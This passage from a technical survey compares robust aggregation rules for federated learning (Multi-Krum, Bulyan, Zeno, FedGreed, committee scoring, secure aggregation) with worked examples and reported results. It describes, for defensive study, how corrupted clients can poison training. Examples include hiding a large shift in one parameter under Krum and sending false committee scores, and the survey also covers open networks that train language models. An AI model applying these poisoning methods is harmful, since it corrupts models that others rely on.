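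The usual form of Multi-Krum computes the scores once and keeps the k updates with the best scores. Blanchard and colleagues mentioned this version but left its proof open. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that it converges for k up to n − b − 2. One software library uses this maximum as its default, according to Calicarpa's *Krum / Multi-Krum*. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* extended the guarantee to k = n − b for the number of neighbours it uses in the scores. Bareilles and colleagues present their bound on the robustness coefficient κ as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, overlooking both earlier results. They also show how the bound changes with k, with its lowest value at k = n − b.

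Only n − f updates are honest, so any larger k includes at least one corrupted update. With k = 9 in the example, the server keeps one of the 100s and gets 108/9 = 12. This happens if the operator sets b = 1 when two clients are corrupted, since k is then n − b = 9. Setting b = 3 causes a much smaller error. The server keeps seven updates and drops one honest value, either 0.8 or 1.2, so the result is 1.03 or 0.97.

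Even k = n − f is safe only if every honest update outranks every corrupted one. When f = b and k = n − b, each honest update that ranks too low is replaced by a corrupted one. Bareilles and colleagues use a similar construction in their proofs. Suppose that, of ten clients, six honest ones send 0, two honest ones send −1, and two corrupted ones send 0.99. The 0s rank highest, and the 0.99s are slightly closer to them than the −1s are, so Multi-Krum with k = 8 keeps the two 0.99s and drops the two −1s. It returns about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25. With k = 6 it would keep only the 0s and return 0, as the trimmed mean does. A smaller k loses some precision but gives more protection against attackers who place their updates just inside the honest spread. Even without an attack, honest clients with unusual data can be dropped like the two that sent −1.

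### One decision per client

Trimming does better than selection in the last example but worse in the original ten-client example. Multi-Krum with k = n − b averages b more updates than the trimmed mean, which helps when corrupted updates stand out. When they do not, it can drop honest updates on one side and keep corrupted ones on the other, whereas the trimmed mean always removes the same number from both ends.

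Selection also helps when honest clients change different parameters. Trimming returned zero when four pairs of honest clients each changed a different parameter and two corrupted clients sent only zeros. Multi-Krum with k = 8 keeps the two zero updates and six of the honest ones, so the model still changes. Krum returns zero here because the zero updates are closest to the others.

Krum's pairwise comparisons take a lot of computation when there are many clients, but they are easy to run in parallel. Flower's code gets all the distances from a single matrix product, since the squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product. El-Mhamdi and colleagues timed Multi-Krum on a graphics card against the median function in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Multi-Krum was faster with up to seven clients when updates had 100,000 parameters,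 and with up to 17 when they had ten million. With many more clients, the pairwise comparisons dominate the running time because their number grows with the square of the number of clients.

A more serious weakness is that one distance summarizes all d parameters. Suppose honest updates vary around their mean with standard deviation σ in each parameter. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ², while the squared distance from the mean to an honest update is only about dσ². A corrupted client can therefore send the honest mean with one parameter shifted by a little less than σ√d, and Krum is likely to choose this update because it is still closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. In a model with a million parameters, the shift can be nearly 1,000σ, in a parameter where honest clients seldom differ by more than a few σ. Multi-Krum divides each such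 client's shift by k but does not remove it, whereas trimming would delete the shifted value.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) drew attention to this leeway of order √d, which attackers can use to steer a neural network towards a bad minimum while training still converges. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that attackers with ordinary resources cannot exploit it well, estimating that finding the most harmful update the rule would still select takes 10²⁰ operations per round with 100 clients, a billion parameters and a precision of 10⁻⁹. But that estimate is for a nearly perfect attack. The shift described above needs only the mean and spread of the honest updates, which take roughly 10¹¹ operations to compute, so the difficult part is getting to see those updates.

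Krum fails in the bit-flip experiment because it returns one client's whole update. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that does this can withstand corruption that affects different parameters in different clients. Multi-Krum has the same problem, because every update it could average may contain an error.

### Bulyan: selecting, then trimming

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* proposes Bulyan, which combines the two kinds of rule:

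1. The server runs Krum, moves the winner to a separate set, and repeats this on the remaining updates until the set holds n − 2b updates.
2. For each parameter, it takes the median of the set's values and averages the n − 4b values closest to that median.

At most b of the selected updates are corrupted, so at least n − 3b are honest. The average includes only n − 4b values, so it excludes any corrupted value that is farther from the median than every honest value. The server therefore drops the 1,000σ shift even if the update that carries it is selected. A corrupted client can still move every parameter by a fraction of σ at once, as it can with the trimmed mean.

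The late rounds of selection may pick a corrupted update, for the same reason that the sixth update picked was a 100 in the ten-client example. The averaging step can tolerate this. Multi-Bulyan, El-Mhamdi and colleagues' variant, stops at n − 2b − 2 updates, so Krum always has at least 2b + 3 to compare. It also applies Multi-Krum at each pass, which uses more of the honest clients' work, and it computes the distances only once.

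Bulyan requires n ≥ 4b + 3, so protecting against two corrupted clients takes at least 11 clients, one more than the running example has. Krum in its original form needs seven, and the trimmed mean needs five. Bulyan also discards more values from honest clients. With 100 clients and b = 10, it averages 60 values per parameter, compared with 80 for the trimmed mean and 90 for Multi-Krum.

A server can also decide whether to keep each client's update separately for each layer of a neural network, rather than once for the whole update or separately for every parameter. *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation* (2025) applies Bulyan layer by layer. By the same arithmetic as above, a corrupted client can hide a shift of about 100σ in one parameter of a 10,000-parameter layer, compared with 1,000σ when the server scores a million parameters together.

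In the experiments of *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024), Bulyan did not consistently beat either Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it did worse than both against some attacks. It held up better in the worst cases, when an attack completely defeated one of the other two. The paper attributes part of Bulyan's weakness to its selection step, which removes honest clients before the trimming begins.

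## Keeping the updates that do best on validation data

Krum ranks each update by its distance to the others, so it needs most clients to be honest and the honest clients to resemble one another. A server with validation data can instead apply each update to a copy of the model and measure how the error changes.

### Zeno

In Zeno, Xie and colleagues combine this measurement with a penalty on size. Let w be the current parameters, u a client's update and L the loss, a measure of the model's error, on a small batch of validation data. The score is

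score(u) = L(w) − L(w + u) − ρ‖u‖²

The first two terms give the estimated fall in loss. ‖u‖² is the squared length of the update, and ρ is a small weight. The penalty favours short updates because a short faulty update does little damage and the honest updates can cancel it more easily. Each round runs as follows:

1. The server collects the n updates.
2. It draws a fresh batch of validation data and scores every update.
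3. It deletes the b updates with the lowest scores.
4. It averages the other n − b whole and adds the result to the model.

The server draws the batch after the updates arrive, so attackers cannot tailor an update to those particular examples.

In the ten-client example, suppose that w is 0 and the validation loss is (w − 1)². This loss is convex, so ρ can be zero. An update of 1.0 lowers the loss from 1 to 0 and scores 1, updates of 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.96, and an update of 100 scores −9,800. With b = 2, the server drops both 100s and returns 1.0. Now suppose that seven of the ten clients are corrupted and send −1, while the three honest ones send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. An update of −1 raises the loss from 1 to 4 and scores −3, so Zeno with b = 7 drops all seven and returns 1.0, whereas the median is −1.

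The proof ranks all the updates by validation score, then ranks the honest ones separately. If f ≤ b, at least n − b updates are honest, so for every k up to n − b, the kth-best update overall scores at least as high as the kth-best honest one. Each update that the server keeps therefore has an honest counterpart that scores no better. A corrupted client can get its update into the average only if the update does about as well on the validation data as an honest one.

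For a convex loss, averaging the kept updates is safe because the loss after applying their average is no higher than the average of the losses after applying each one. Neural network losses are not convex, so the loss at the average can be higher, but the length penalty offsets the excess if its weight ρ is at least half the size of the strongest downward curvature. Xie and colleagues still recommend a small ρ in practice, because a large one makes the score depend more on an update's length than on how much it reduces the loss.

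This argument needs only one honest client, not an honest majority. The operator must still choose b, and if b is too low, the server keeps corrupted updates. With seven corrupted clients and b = 6, the server in the example keeps one update of −1 and returns 0.5. Setting b too high reduces precision. The bound on the squared gradient, averaged over training, contains the term 2(b − f + 1)(n − f)V/(n − b)², where V is the variance of one honest gradient. With 20 clients, 12 of them corrupted, this term is 0.25V for b = 12 and 5V for b = 16.

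A single validation example can be too few, although Xie and colleagues also conclude that one is enough in theory because their bound does not depend on how noisy the scores are. Their proof wrongly averages over the validation examples as if the choice of updates did not depend on them. Suppose the examples are the numbers 1 and −1 in equal shares, the model is a single number, and the loss is its squared distance from the example. The best model is 0. Two corrupted clients send updates that move the model to 1 and −1, and an honest client sends one that moves it close to 0. If the server draws one example and keeps one update, it always keeps a corrupted one, because one of them fits the example perfectly. With 100 examples, it almost always keeps the honest update.

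The experiments used 20 clients, the CIFAR-10 images and four validation examples per round. With no corrupted clients, training with Zeno (b = 4) was as fast as with the plain mean. With 12 clients training on flipped labels, Zeno did much better than the mean, the median and Krum. When 12 clients sent reversed gradients, only Zeno did not diverge. Zeno worked even with one validation example, but these corrupted clients did not try to exploit the scoring. The plain mean still worked with eight reversed gradients, because the 12 honest ones outnumbered them and the average was about a fifth of the honest step.

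Scoring also takes little computation. The server computes the loss of 21 models, the current one and one for each update, on four examples each. If we count the loss of one model on one example as d operations, scoring takes 84d operations, compared with 190d for the pairwise distances in Krum.

### Scoring an update by its effect on the average

Zeno tests each update alone. The server can also score a client by how much the validation error changes when that client's update is left out of the average. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule of this kind under the name RONI ("reject on negative impact").

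In the ten-client example with two 100s, the average of all updates is 20.8 and its loss is about 392. Removing one of the 100s lowers the average to 12 and the loss to 121, so that client's score is −271. Removing one of the honest 1.0s raises the average to 23 and the loss to 484, so that client's score is 92.

The drawback is that one client among many barely moves the average. With 50 clients in a round, the server has to detect the effect of one fiftieth of the total, and accuracy on 100 examples changes only in steps of one percentage point. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 clients, 50 per round, and a = 1, RONI's results varied with the attack. With 15% of the clients corrupted, it reached 62.4% and 70.4% accuracy under two attacks, compared with 48.8% and 57.5% for the trimmed mean. Under a third attack it reached 48.5%, slightly below the trimmed mean's 50.8%. These are the highest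 accuracies during training, so they overstate the final accuracy of every rule whose accuracy later fell.

Wu and colleagues propose FedGraM, a rule that needs only one validation example per class. The server feeds these examples into each client's model and records the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model computes before its final decision layers. In a good model, the embeddings of different classes point in different directions. The server drops the 30% of models whose embeddings overlap most across classes and averages the rest. Early in training, this measure with ten examples separated the clients' models better than accuracy on 100 examples did. Under the three attacks above, FedGraM reached between 72% and 74% accuracy.

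An attacker who knows FedGraM's selection rule can train a model to scatter its embeddings without classifying anything correctly. This attack cut FedGraM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22% when the clients' data were nearly alike (a = 10). Replacing the plain average of the selected models with their trimmed mean brought accuracy back to 72%, because the attacker's models differ greatly from honest ones.

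### FedGreed

Zeno and FedGraM fix the number of updates to drop in advance. Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, let the validation data determine it, which is one of several ways to handle an unknown f. In each round the server works as follows:

1. It computes the validation loss of every client's model, which is the shared model plus that client's update.
2. It ranks the models, lowest loss first, and takes the first as its candidate.
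3. It averages the next model in the ranking into the candidate.
4. If this lowers the loss, the average becomes the new candidate and the server repeats step 3. Otherwise it undoes the last addition and stops.

Kritharakis and colleagues also describe the rule as choosing the best of n candidates, which are the top model, the average of the top two, and so on up to the average of all n. This can give a different result from the algorithm in the paper, which stops the first time adding a model raises the loss, even though adding the next one might lower it again.

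The new shared model never has a higher validation loss than the best single model. If at least one client is honest, the shared model therefore does at least as well on the validation data as that client's model. The server can ensure that at least one client is honest by training a model on its own trusted data. But the guarantee is weak, because a single client's model can be much worse than the average of all the honest ones.

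An adaptive k can overfit the validation data, but it does better than a fixed k when f exceeds b. Suppose the server's validation data differ a little from the clients' data, so that the loss in the ten-client example is lowest at 1.16. Zeno with b = 2 still keeps the eight honest updates and returns 1.0. FedGreed starts with 1.2 and adds a 1.1, which gives 1.15 and lowers the loss. Adding the other 1.1 would give 1.13 and raise the loss, so the server stops with k = 2 and returns 1.15. Zeno is less affected by the peculiarities of the validation data because it averages more updates. If a third client sends 100 in place of an honest 1.0, Zeno with b = 2 must keep one of the 100s and returns 13.4, while FedGreed still returns 1.15.

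### FedGreed's tests

Kritharakis and colleagues trained image classifiers with ten clients for 50 rounds. From round 10 on, three, five or eight of the clients were corrupted. They either flipped their labels or added random noise with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1 to their updates. Differences between clients were mild (Dirichlet parameter 1) or extreme (0.1). The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over the rounds under attack and over three runs. Random guessing gives 10%.

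| Attack | a | f | FedGreed | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1 | 3 | 63.16 | 49.72 | 56.21 |
| Label flipping | 1 | 5 | 61.56 | 22.65 | 33.66 |
| Label flipping | 1 | 8 | 52.47 | 6.27 | 8.71 |
| Noise | 1 | 3 | 63.35 | 63.36 | 12.77 |
| Noise | 1 | 5 | 61.62 | 10.96 | 10.65 |
| Noise | 1 | 8 | 32.75 | 10.24 | 10.84 |
| Label flipping | 0.1 | 3 | 43.52 | 23.20 | 34.50 |
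| Label flipping | 0.1 | 5 | 37.55 | 20.69 | 24.85 |
| Label flipping | 0.1 | 8 | 17.42 | 15.28 | 14.67 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 3 | 10.15 | 23.83 | 11.40 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 5 | 10.07 | 16.16 | 9.87 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 8 | 10.21 | 10.03 | 10.16 |

FedGreed did best in every label-flipping test, and at a = 1 it kept more than half its accuracy even with eight of ten clients corrupted. Without an attack, it was as accurate as the plain mean, with both reaching about 65% at a = 1.

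The comparison with the trimmed mean is unfair, however. Its trimming fraction was β = 0.2, so b was 2, but at least three of the ten clients were corrupted in every attack test, which put all of these tests outside its guarantee. The 12.77% with three clients adding noise at a = 1 shows what happens when the operator sets b too low, and is little evidence of how the trimmed mean would do with b = 3. Multi-Krum had b = f and k = n − f, and it matched FedGreed in the test with three noisy clients. Its guarantee did not cover the tests with five or eight corrupted clients. At b = 8, the original number of neighbours, n − b − 2, is zero, so the scores are meaningless.

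Under noise at a = 0.1, FedGreed scored below 20% on CIFAR-10 even with three corrupted clients, while Multi-Krum scored 23.83%. The gap was much larger on Fashion-MNIST, where FedGreed scored 19.39% and Multi-Krum 79.83%. Across the three datasets, FedGreed scored below 20% in seven of the nine tests with noise and a = 0.1, although Kritharakis and colleagues call this vulnerability rare. The two exceptions were on the easy MNIST digits.

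Their explanation is that a client with very skewed data trains a model that does badly on balanced validation data, so its loss may be no better than a corrupted client's. Suppose the validation data has ten equally common classes and a client has seen almost nothing but dogs. If its model gives the correct class a probability of 0.1% on examples from the other nine classes, its loss is about 6.2. A model that guesses uniformly has a loss of only 2.3, so it can rank above the honest client's model.

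The validation data in these tests were also nearly ideal. The server scored updates on half of the official test set. For CIFAR-10, that half was 5,000 labelled images, as many as an average client held for training. The table reports accuracy on the other half, so the scoring and evaluation data came from the same source.

### How well the validation data represent the clients

Scoring by loss is reliable only if an update that lowers the loss on the server's data also lowers it on the clients' data. Zeno's theorem assumes that the validation loss equals the overall training loss on average. For the test with non-i.i.d. clients, Xie and colleagues let the server draw its examples from the whole training set. That suits volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out data it already has, but not hospitals or phones, whose data the server never sees.

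If the validation data lack a class, the server cannot detect when a corrupted update ruins the model on that class or when an honest update improves it. When Wu and colleagues removed half or more of the classes from the server's examples, FedGraM still resisted some attacks but failed against one on all three datasets. They suggest that clients could pool examples of the missing classes, but corrupted clients could then contribute examples too.

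A skewed validation set can lower accuracy even when no clients are corrupted. FLTrust weights each update by its agreement with one computed on the server's own examples. *XFED* (2026) reports that, without corrupted clients, FLTrust's accuracy on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, was 73.9% when 10% of the server's examples came from one class, 68.5% at 50%, and 60.2% at 90%. *FedIDM* (2026) also found that FLTrust performs worse when the server's data deviate from the overall distribution. These results are only indirect evidence about selection, because FLTrust weights updates instead of selecting them.

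In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) trained on MNIST with 50 clients, ten of which had wrong labels, and sampled ten clients per round. The server measured how each update changed the accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. An honest update from a client with unusual data can lower this accuracy, so the server did not require an improvement. It rejected an update only if its effect was far below the round's median, or if its direction and length were too unlike those of the other updates. At a = 0.5, the server kept 90.3% of the honest updates and 4.2% of the corrupted ones. At a = 0.1, it kept fewer honest updates (76.9%) and more corrupted ones (11.5%).

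Rejecting updates also lowered accuracy at a = 0.1. The full method reached 95.3%, compared with 96.4% when the server used the scores only as weights and rejected nothing. Shrestha and Joshi attribute the difference to the honest updates that the server threw away.

Validation data can also go out of date. Choi and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose patients change after a disease outbreak. An old validation set then penalises updates that fit the new patients. Their system takes its test examples from the clients, so it can refresh the examples as the patients change.

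*FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a matching dataset on the server as a strong assumption and has a third-party auditor hold the data instead. The server no longer has to hold the data, but someone still has to find representative examples. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The server trained on its own examples as part of the defence, and accuracy improved significantly even though the dataset was small and its distribution differed from the clients'. Such data may therefore be good enough to train on, but it could still be too skewed to rank honest clients fairly.

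### Open networks that train language models

Validation data are easy to obtain when the training data are public. This is the case in networks that train language models on computers contributed by strangers, and some of these networks do average only the top-scoring participants. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe such a scheme, called Gauntlet, which the company Templar AI used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could join, and the network paid participants in cryptocurrency tokens according to their scores. A checking computer, the validator, worked as follows:

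1. In each round it scored about five randomly chosen participants by how much their updates lowered the loss on random training text.
2. It ranked the five and adjusted a running rating for each participant, using a system designed for rating players of games.
3. It multiplied the rating by a second number, which rises if a participant's updates regularly lower the loss more on text assigned to that participant than on random text. Somebody who copies another participant's update gains nothing here.
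4. It gave the 15 participants with the highest products equal weight in the average and everyone else zero.

The ratings are necessary because a participant's loss score varies a lot from round to round, while its rank among the others is steadier. But the validator scores only about five updates per round and averages 15, so it accepts most of them based on the sender's record. A participant with a good record can therefore get a bad update included before its rating falls. Gauntlet limits the damage by scaling all updates to the same length, so that no participant contributes more than a fifteenth of the total. Lidin and colleagues consider this scaling harmless because every participant trains on i.i.d. samples of the same text, so honest updates should have similar lengths.

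After 20,000 rounds, the model scored 51.0%, 71.4% and 59.2% on three standard language tests. A model trained conventionally for the same number of steps scored 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9%. The comparison is inexact because the participants may have processed more text than the conventional run did.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used Gauntlet in training a model with 72 billion parameters, at the time the largest that participants had trained together over the internet. The network was open, whereas earlier large runs of this kind had admitted only approved participants. The validator selected at most 20 updates per round and scaled them relative to their median length. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the validator kept 16.9, so it dropped about 31%. It also rejected updates that were merely poor or failed its technical checks, so the number dropped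 is not a bound on corruption. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. Nobody set or knew the number of corrupted participants, so the result does not show how large a share of them the scheme can withstand.

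## Trimming the scores that clients give one another

The examples that best represent the clients' data are on the clients' own machines, so a server without good validation data can have clients test one another's updates. Corrupted clients can then send false scores as well as bad updates. Trimming the scores limits the effect of false ones, just as trimming parameter values limits the effect of extreme values.

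*A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system of this kind, which replaces the server with a committee of clients and a blockchain, a shared record that no participant can rewrite alone. Each committee member measures the accuracy of every update on its own data, and the median of these accuracies is the update's score. In *FIDELIS* (2025), every client checks every update, and an update needs more than half the votes to enter the average. With 100 clients this takes 10,000 checks per round, while a committee of 21 for each update takes 2,100.

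### Two rounds of discarding

SLVR, the system of Choi and colleagues, trims the scores and then selects whole updates. A small group of computers, the computing nodes, does the work. Each round runs as follows:

1. Every client sends the nodes its update and a random sample of its training examples, both in a form that no single node can read.
2. For each update, the nodes draw 2b + 1 clients at random as its committee.
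3. On each committee member's examples, the nodes measure the accuracy of the current model with and without the update. The gain is one score, somewhere between −1 and 1.
4. The nodes sort the update's 2b + 1 scores, drop the b/2 highest and the b/2 lowest, and average the remaining b + 1.
5. They rank the updates by these averages and keep the top 1 − b/n share.
6. They also drop any update whose norm exceeds a fixed multiple of the median norm, 1.5 in the formal description.
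7. They combine the remaining updates and reveal only the result.

With n = 100 and b = 10, each update has a committee of 21. The nodes drop the five highest and five lowest scores, average the other 11, and keep 90 updates, minus any whose norm exceeds the limit. The norm limit matters most early in training, when accuracy is an unstable indicator of which updates are harmful.

### False scores that survive the cut

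Committee members supply examples and the nodes run the tests, so a corrupted member can distort the scores only through its examples, for instance by mislabelling them. Securing the software does not prevent this. *CrowdGuard* (2022) runs the checks inside protected hardware on the clients' machines, but a corrupted client can still feed it manipulated examples.

A committee of 2b + 1 always has an honest majority if f ≤ b, but the trimmed average can still be unsafe. Suppose that all ten corrupted clients are on the committee for a corrupted update and that it gets the maximum score of 1 on their data. The nodes cut five of these scores and keep the other five. If the update lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on every honest member's data, its average is (5 × 1 − 6 × 0.3)/11 = 0.29. An honest update late in training might raise accuracy by 0.01. If the same committee scored it and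 the corrupted members gave it −1, its average would be (−5 + 6 × 0.01)/11 = −0.45.

Cutting ten scores at each end would solve this problem by leaving only the median, which lies between two honest scores whatever the corrupted members do. But this discards most of the committee's evidence. If each member supplies ten examples, every score is a multiple of 0.1, so the median gain of most honest updates would be exactly zero and the ranking would be full of ties. An average of 11 scores changes in steps of less than 0.01. Choi and colleagues say they use a trimmed mean for numerical stability.

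The trimmed average is therefore safe only if at most five corrupted clients are on the committee. Random drawing makes this very likely. Write C(m, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from m. The probability that a committee of 21, drawn from 100 clients of whom ten are corrupted, contains exactly j corrupted ones is

P(j) = C(10, j) · C(90, 21 − j) / C(100, 21).

This gives 0.471% for six, 0.053% for seven and 0.004% for eight or more, a total of about 0.53%. The average committee has 2.1 corrupted members.

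Each committee has a 0.53% chance of being compromised, meaning that more than five of its members are corrupted. The nodes draw 100 committees per round, so a compromised one turns up about every two rounds. Ten of the 100 committees judge corrupted updates, and one of these ten is compromised about once in 19 rounds, or half as often if the nodes never put clients on their own committees.

Such a committee usually does little damage. With six corrupted members, one false score of 1 survives trimming and adds 1/11 to the average, which offsets an average loss of ten points on the data of the ten honest members whose scores remain. The update then enters the model with a limited length and a weight of about 1/90, and the nodes draw new committees in the next round.

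The protection weakens quickly as the corrupted share grows. With b = 20 and 20 corrupted clients, a committee has 41 members and the nodes cut ten scores at each end. By the same formula, more than ten members are corrupted in about 12% of committees. The nodes always cut about a quarter of the scores at each end, so once more than a quarter of all clients are corrupted, the average committee has more corrupted members than there are scores cut at each end.

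### Choosing who sits on the committee

The calculation assumes that attackers cannot influence the draw. The blockchain system of 2020 fills its next committee with the clients whose updates scored best, on the reasoning that an honest first committee will never admit a corrupted client. Corrupted clients can still join the committee by sending good updates until they hold enough seats.

*A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee (2021)* describes another drawback of electing the top scorers. The first committee favours updates that suit its own data, so the clients it elects tend to favour the same kind of update, and the initial choice of committee influences the whole training run. The paper's system therefore takes its next committee from the middle of the ranking.

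*PoCQ* (2026) derives the assignment from a hash of the previous block in a blockchain, so anyone can recompute it and no client can influence it. Its validators compare each update with the others they hold rather than testing it on their own data, which means mislabelled examples in that data cannot distort their judgements.

SLVR draws its committees using a counter and a random key that the computing nodes agree on before training starts. Clients cannot predict the draw, but a corrupted node that holds the key can work out every future committee. That node could tell the corrupted clients which rounds will give one of them a favourable committee, and they could save their most harmful updates for those rounds.

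### Sorting numbers that nobody may see

In the systems described so far, the server could usually read every update. Attackers have reconstructed training examples from individual updates, so many federated systems use secure aggregation, in which the server learns only the sum of the updates.

Secret sharing is one way to add clients' numbers without any node seeing them. A client that wants to send the number 7 to three nodes picks two random numbers below 101, say 45 and 80, and then a third, 84, so that the three add up to 7 after subtracting multiples of 101. Each node gets one of these numbers, called a share, which reveals nothing by itself. Another client splits 5 into 60, 13 and 33 in the same way. Each node adds its two shares, which gives 105, 93 and 117. These add up to 315, and subtracting 303 leaves 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

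Comparing two hidden numbers is much harder. In the example, the first node holds a share of 45 for the larger number and 60 for the smaller one, so it can't tell from its shares which number is larger. The nodes have to exchange messages for every comparison. They must also make the same comparisons whatever the data, because otherwise the pattern of swaps would reveal the order.

This makes the trimmed mean of the updates demanding to compute, since it sorts n values for every parameter. With 100 clients and ResNet-18, an image network of about 11 million parameters, the nodes would need about 11 million sorts of 100 numbers per round. SLVR needs only 100 sorts of 21 scores and a few sorts of 100 numbers, however large the model is. But it also has to test the models under secret sharing, which takes many steps too.

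One way to avoid sorting is to check only the combined model, which the server may see anyway. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), randomly chosen clients test this model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. The vote is meant to detect backdoors, which make a model misclassify inputs chosen by the attacker but behave normally on all others. In tests on two image datasets, it detected up to 100% of the attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 5% of clean models. But the server cannot remove the bad update from the sum, so it has to discard the whole round, including the honest clients' updates.

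*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) finds the median of the clients' values for a parameter by counting instead of sorting. The system announces a threshold, and each client secret-shares a 1 if its value is no larger than the threshold and a 0 otherwise. The total shows whether the median lies above or below the threshold, and the next threshold halves the remaining range. For values between −1 and 1 and a precision of 0.001, this takes 11 rounds. Small committees check that every secret-shared value is a 0 or a 1, so a corrupted client can change each count by at most one.

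These committees hold the shares, so a corrupted one could expose or falsify the computation. Touat and colleagues calculate how large the committees must be to keep the chance of failure at 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. A far higher chance, 0.53%, is acceptable in SLVR because a bad scoring committee cannot read any updates and usually does only a little harm.

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses encryption instead of secret sharing. Each client multiplies its encrypted values by a random number r that nobody knows, and the servers decrypt only differences such as r(x − y), whose sign shows which value is larger. But since r is the same for all clients in a round, the servers can also see the relative sizes of the differences, for instance that one pair of clients differs three times as much as another. For a small model of 100,000 parameters, the trimmed mean needs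 0.06 GB of communication with ten clients, 2.3 GB with 100 and 5.9 GB with 200, compared with 26 GB for Krum with 200.

### What the extreme values give away

It is tempting to compute the trimmed mean from the sum, which is cheap to obtain securely. Yu, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?*, use the identity

trimmed mean = (sum of all values − the b largest − the b smallest) / (n − 2b).

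In the ten-client example with b = 2, the sum is 208 and the four extreme values are 0.8, 0.9, 100 and 100. Subtracting them leaves 6.3, and dividing by 6 gives 1.05. Everyone who does this calculation learns the four values, two of which belong to honest clients.

With 100 clients and b = 10, the calculation exposes 20 of the 100 values for each parameter. On average, a client would reveal a fifth of its update, which is over two million numbers for ResNet-18, and a client with unusual data would reveal more. The clients' identities are also sensitive. Yu and colleagues show that if participants neither encrypt their messages nor use secret sharing, an eavesdropper who reads all the messages always learns who holds the top values in an exact top-k calculation.

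SLVR avoids both leaks. The nodes multiply each update by a hidden number, 1 if it passed or 0 if it failed, and add the products, so they never learn which clients they rejected. This also makes attacks harder, because a corrupted client gets no direct report of whether its update was accepted. For the same reason, *NOMAI* (2026) keeps its limit on the size of gradients secret. But everybody sees the new model after each round and may be able to infer something about the training data from it. Choi and colleagues leave this problem open and suggest adding random noise.

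### Tests against attackers who know the rule

Choi and colleagues trained image classifiers with 100 clients, ten of them corrupted, and a = 0.5. In the strongest attack, the corrupted clients know the rule and set their committee scores directly, giving 1 to every corrupted update and −1 to every honest one. They prove that no other way of faking scores helps the corrupted clients more. Scores computed from real examples could not do as much damage. If the current model is right on a share p of a client's examples, an update can gain at most 1 − p on them and lose at most p, so the client's scores for any two updates can differ by at most 1, rather than 2.

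The table shows test accuracy in per cent after 500 rounds under this attack, averaged over ten runs. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers. The other rules check each update on its own.

| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit from the clients' median | 88.3 | 70.9 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| Norm limit from public data | 45.4 | 58.3 | 18.9 | 12.2 |
| Distance from an update on public data | 96.5 | 79.8 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
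| Similarity to the previous global update | 86.3 | 71.4 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| SLVR | 97.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 73.3 |

All the rules reached 77% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under simpler attacks (added noise, flipped labels and reversed updates). Their results differ only when attackers adapt. Against a norm limit, for example, the attackers send the longest update allowed in a harmful direction. An accuracy test detects the harm directly. With 20 corrupted clients, SLVR still reached 72% on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 rounds, although about one committee in eight would have had more corrupted members than the trimming removes.

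However, the attack was probably not the worst possible. The proof covers the false scores but not the updates. The attackers chose each update by moving the model as far as they could in the wrong direction while its accuracy on their own data still ranked in the top half of honest models. Such an update would often be accepted without any false scores, so attackers who also used false scores could have sent a more harmful one.

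The comparison also leaves out any rule that scores updates by loss or accuracy on the server's own data, as Zeno does. The tests set aside 10,000 labelled examples for the rules that use public data, so such a rule would have been easy to add. Without it, we can't tell how much of SLVR's advantage comes from using the clients' data and how much comes simply from testing accuracy.

### When the clients' data change

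In another set of tests, 100 clients started with MNIST digits. Every 100 or 250 rounds, either 20 of them switched to SVHN or 20 new clients with SVHN joined. The rules with norm limits rejected the SVHN updates because these had much larger norms than the MNIST updates, and the accuracy of those rules stalled or fell. SLVR kept improving on both datasets.

But Choi and colleagues switched off SLVR's own norm limit for these tests, and they describe no attack during them. That limit is a multiple of the median norm, the same kind of limit that made one of the competing rules reject the new clients. The tests therefore do not show that the full system can resist attackers and adapt to new data at the same time.

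It is also unclear how much the scores contributed. When 20 of 100 clients hold SVHN data, a committee of 21 includes about four of them. An update that helps a lot on SVHN gets its highest scores from these four, and with b = 10 the nodes would usually trim all four scores. But the nodes would discard only ten updates, so at least ten of the 20 SVHN updates would enter the average even if they scored badly. The model could have learned the new digits for this reason alone.

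### Running costs

Choi and colleagues timed the secure calculations on one laptop simulating three nodes, with ten validation examples per client. The table gives times in seconds for ten clients with b = 1. LeNet-5 is a small network with 60,000 parameters. The fast link carries 1 gigabit per second, while the slow one carries 200 megabits per second and has longer delays.

| Step | LeNet-5, fast link | ResNet-18, fast link | ResNet-18, slow link |
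|---|---|---|---|
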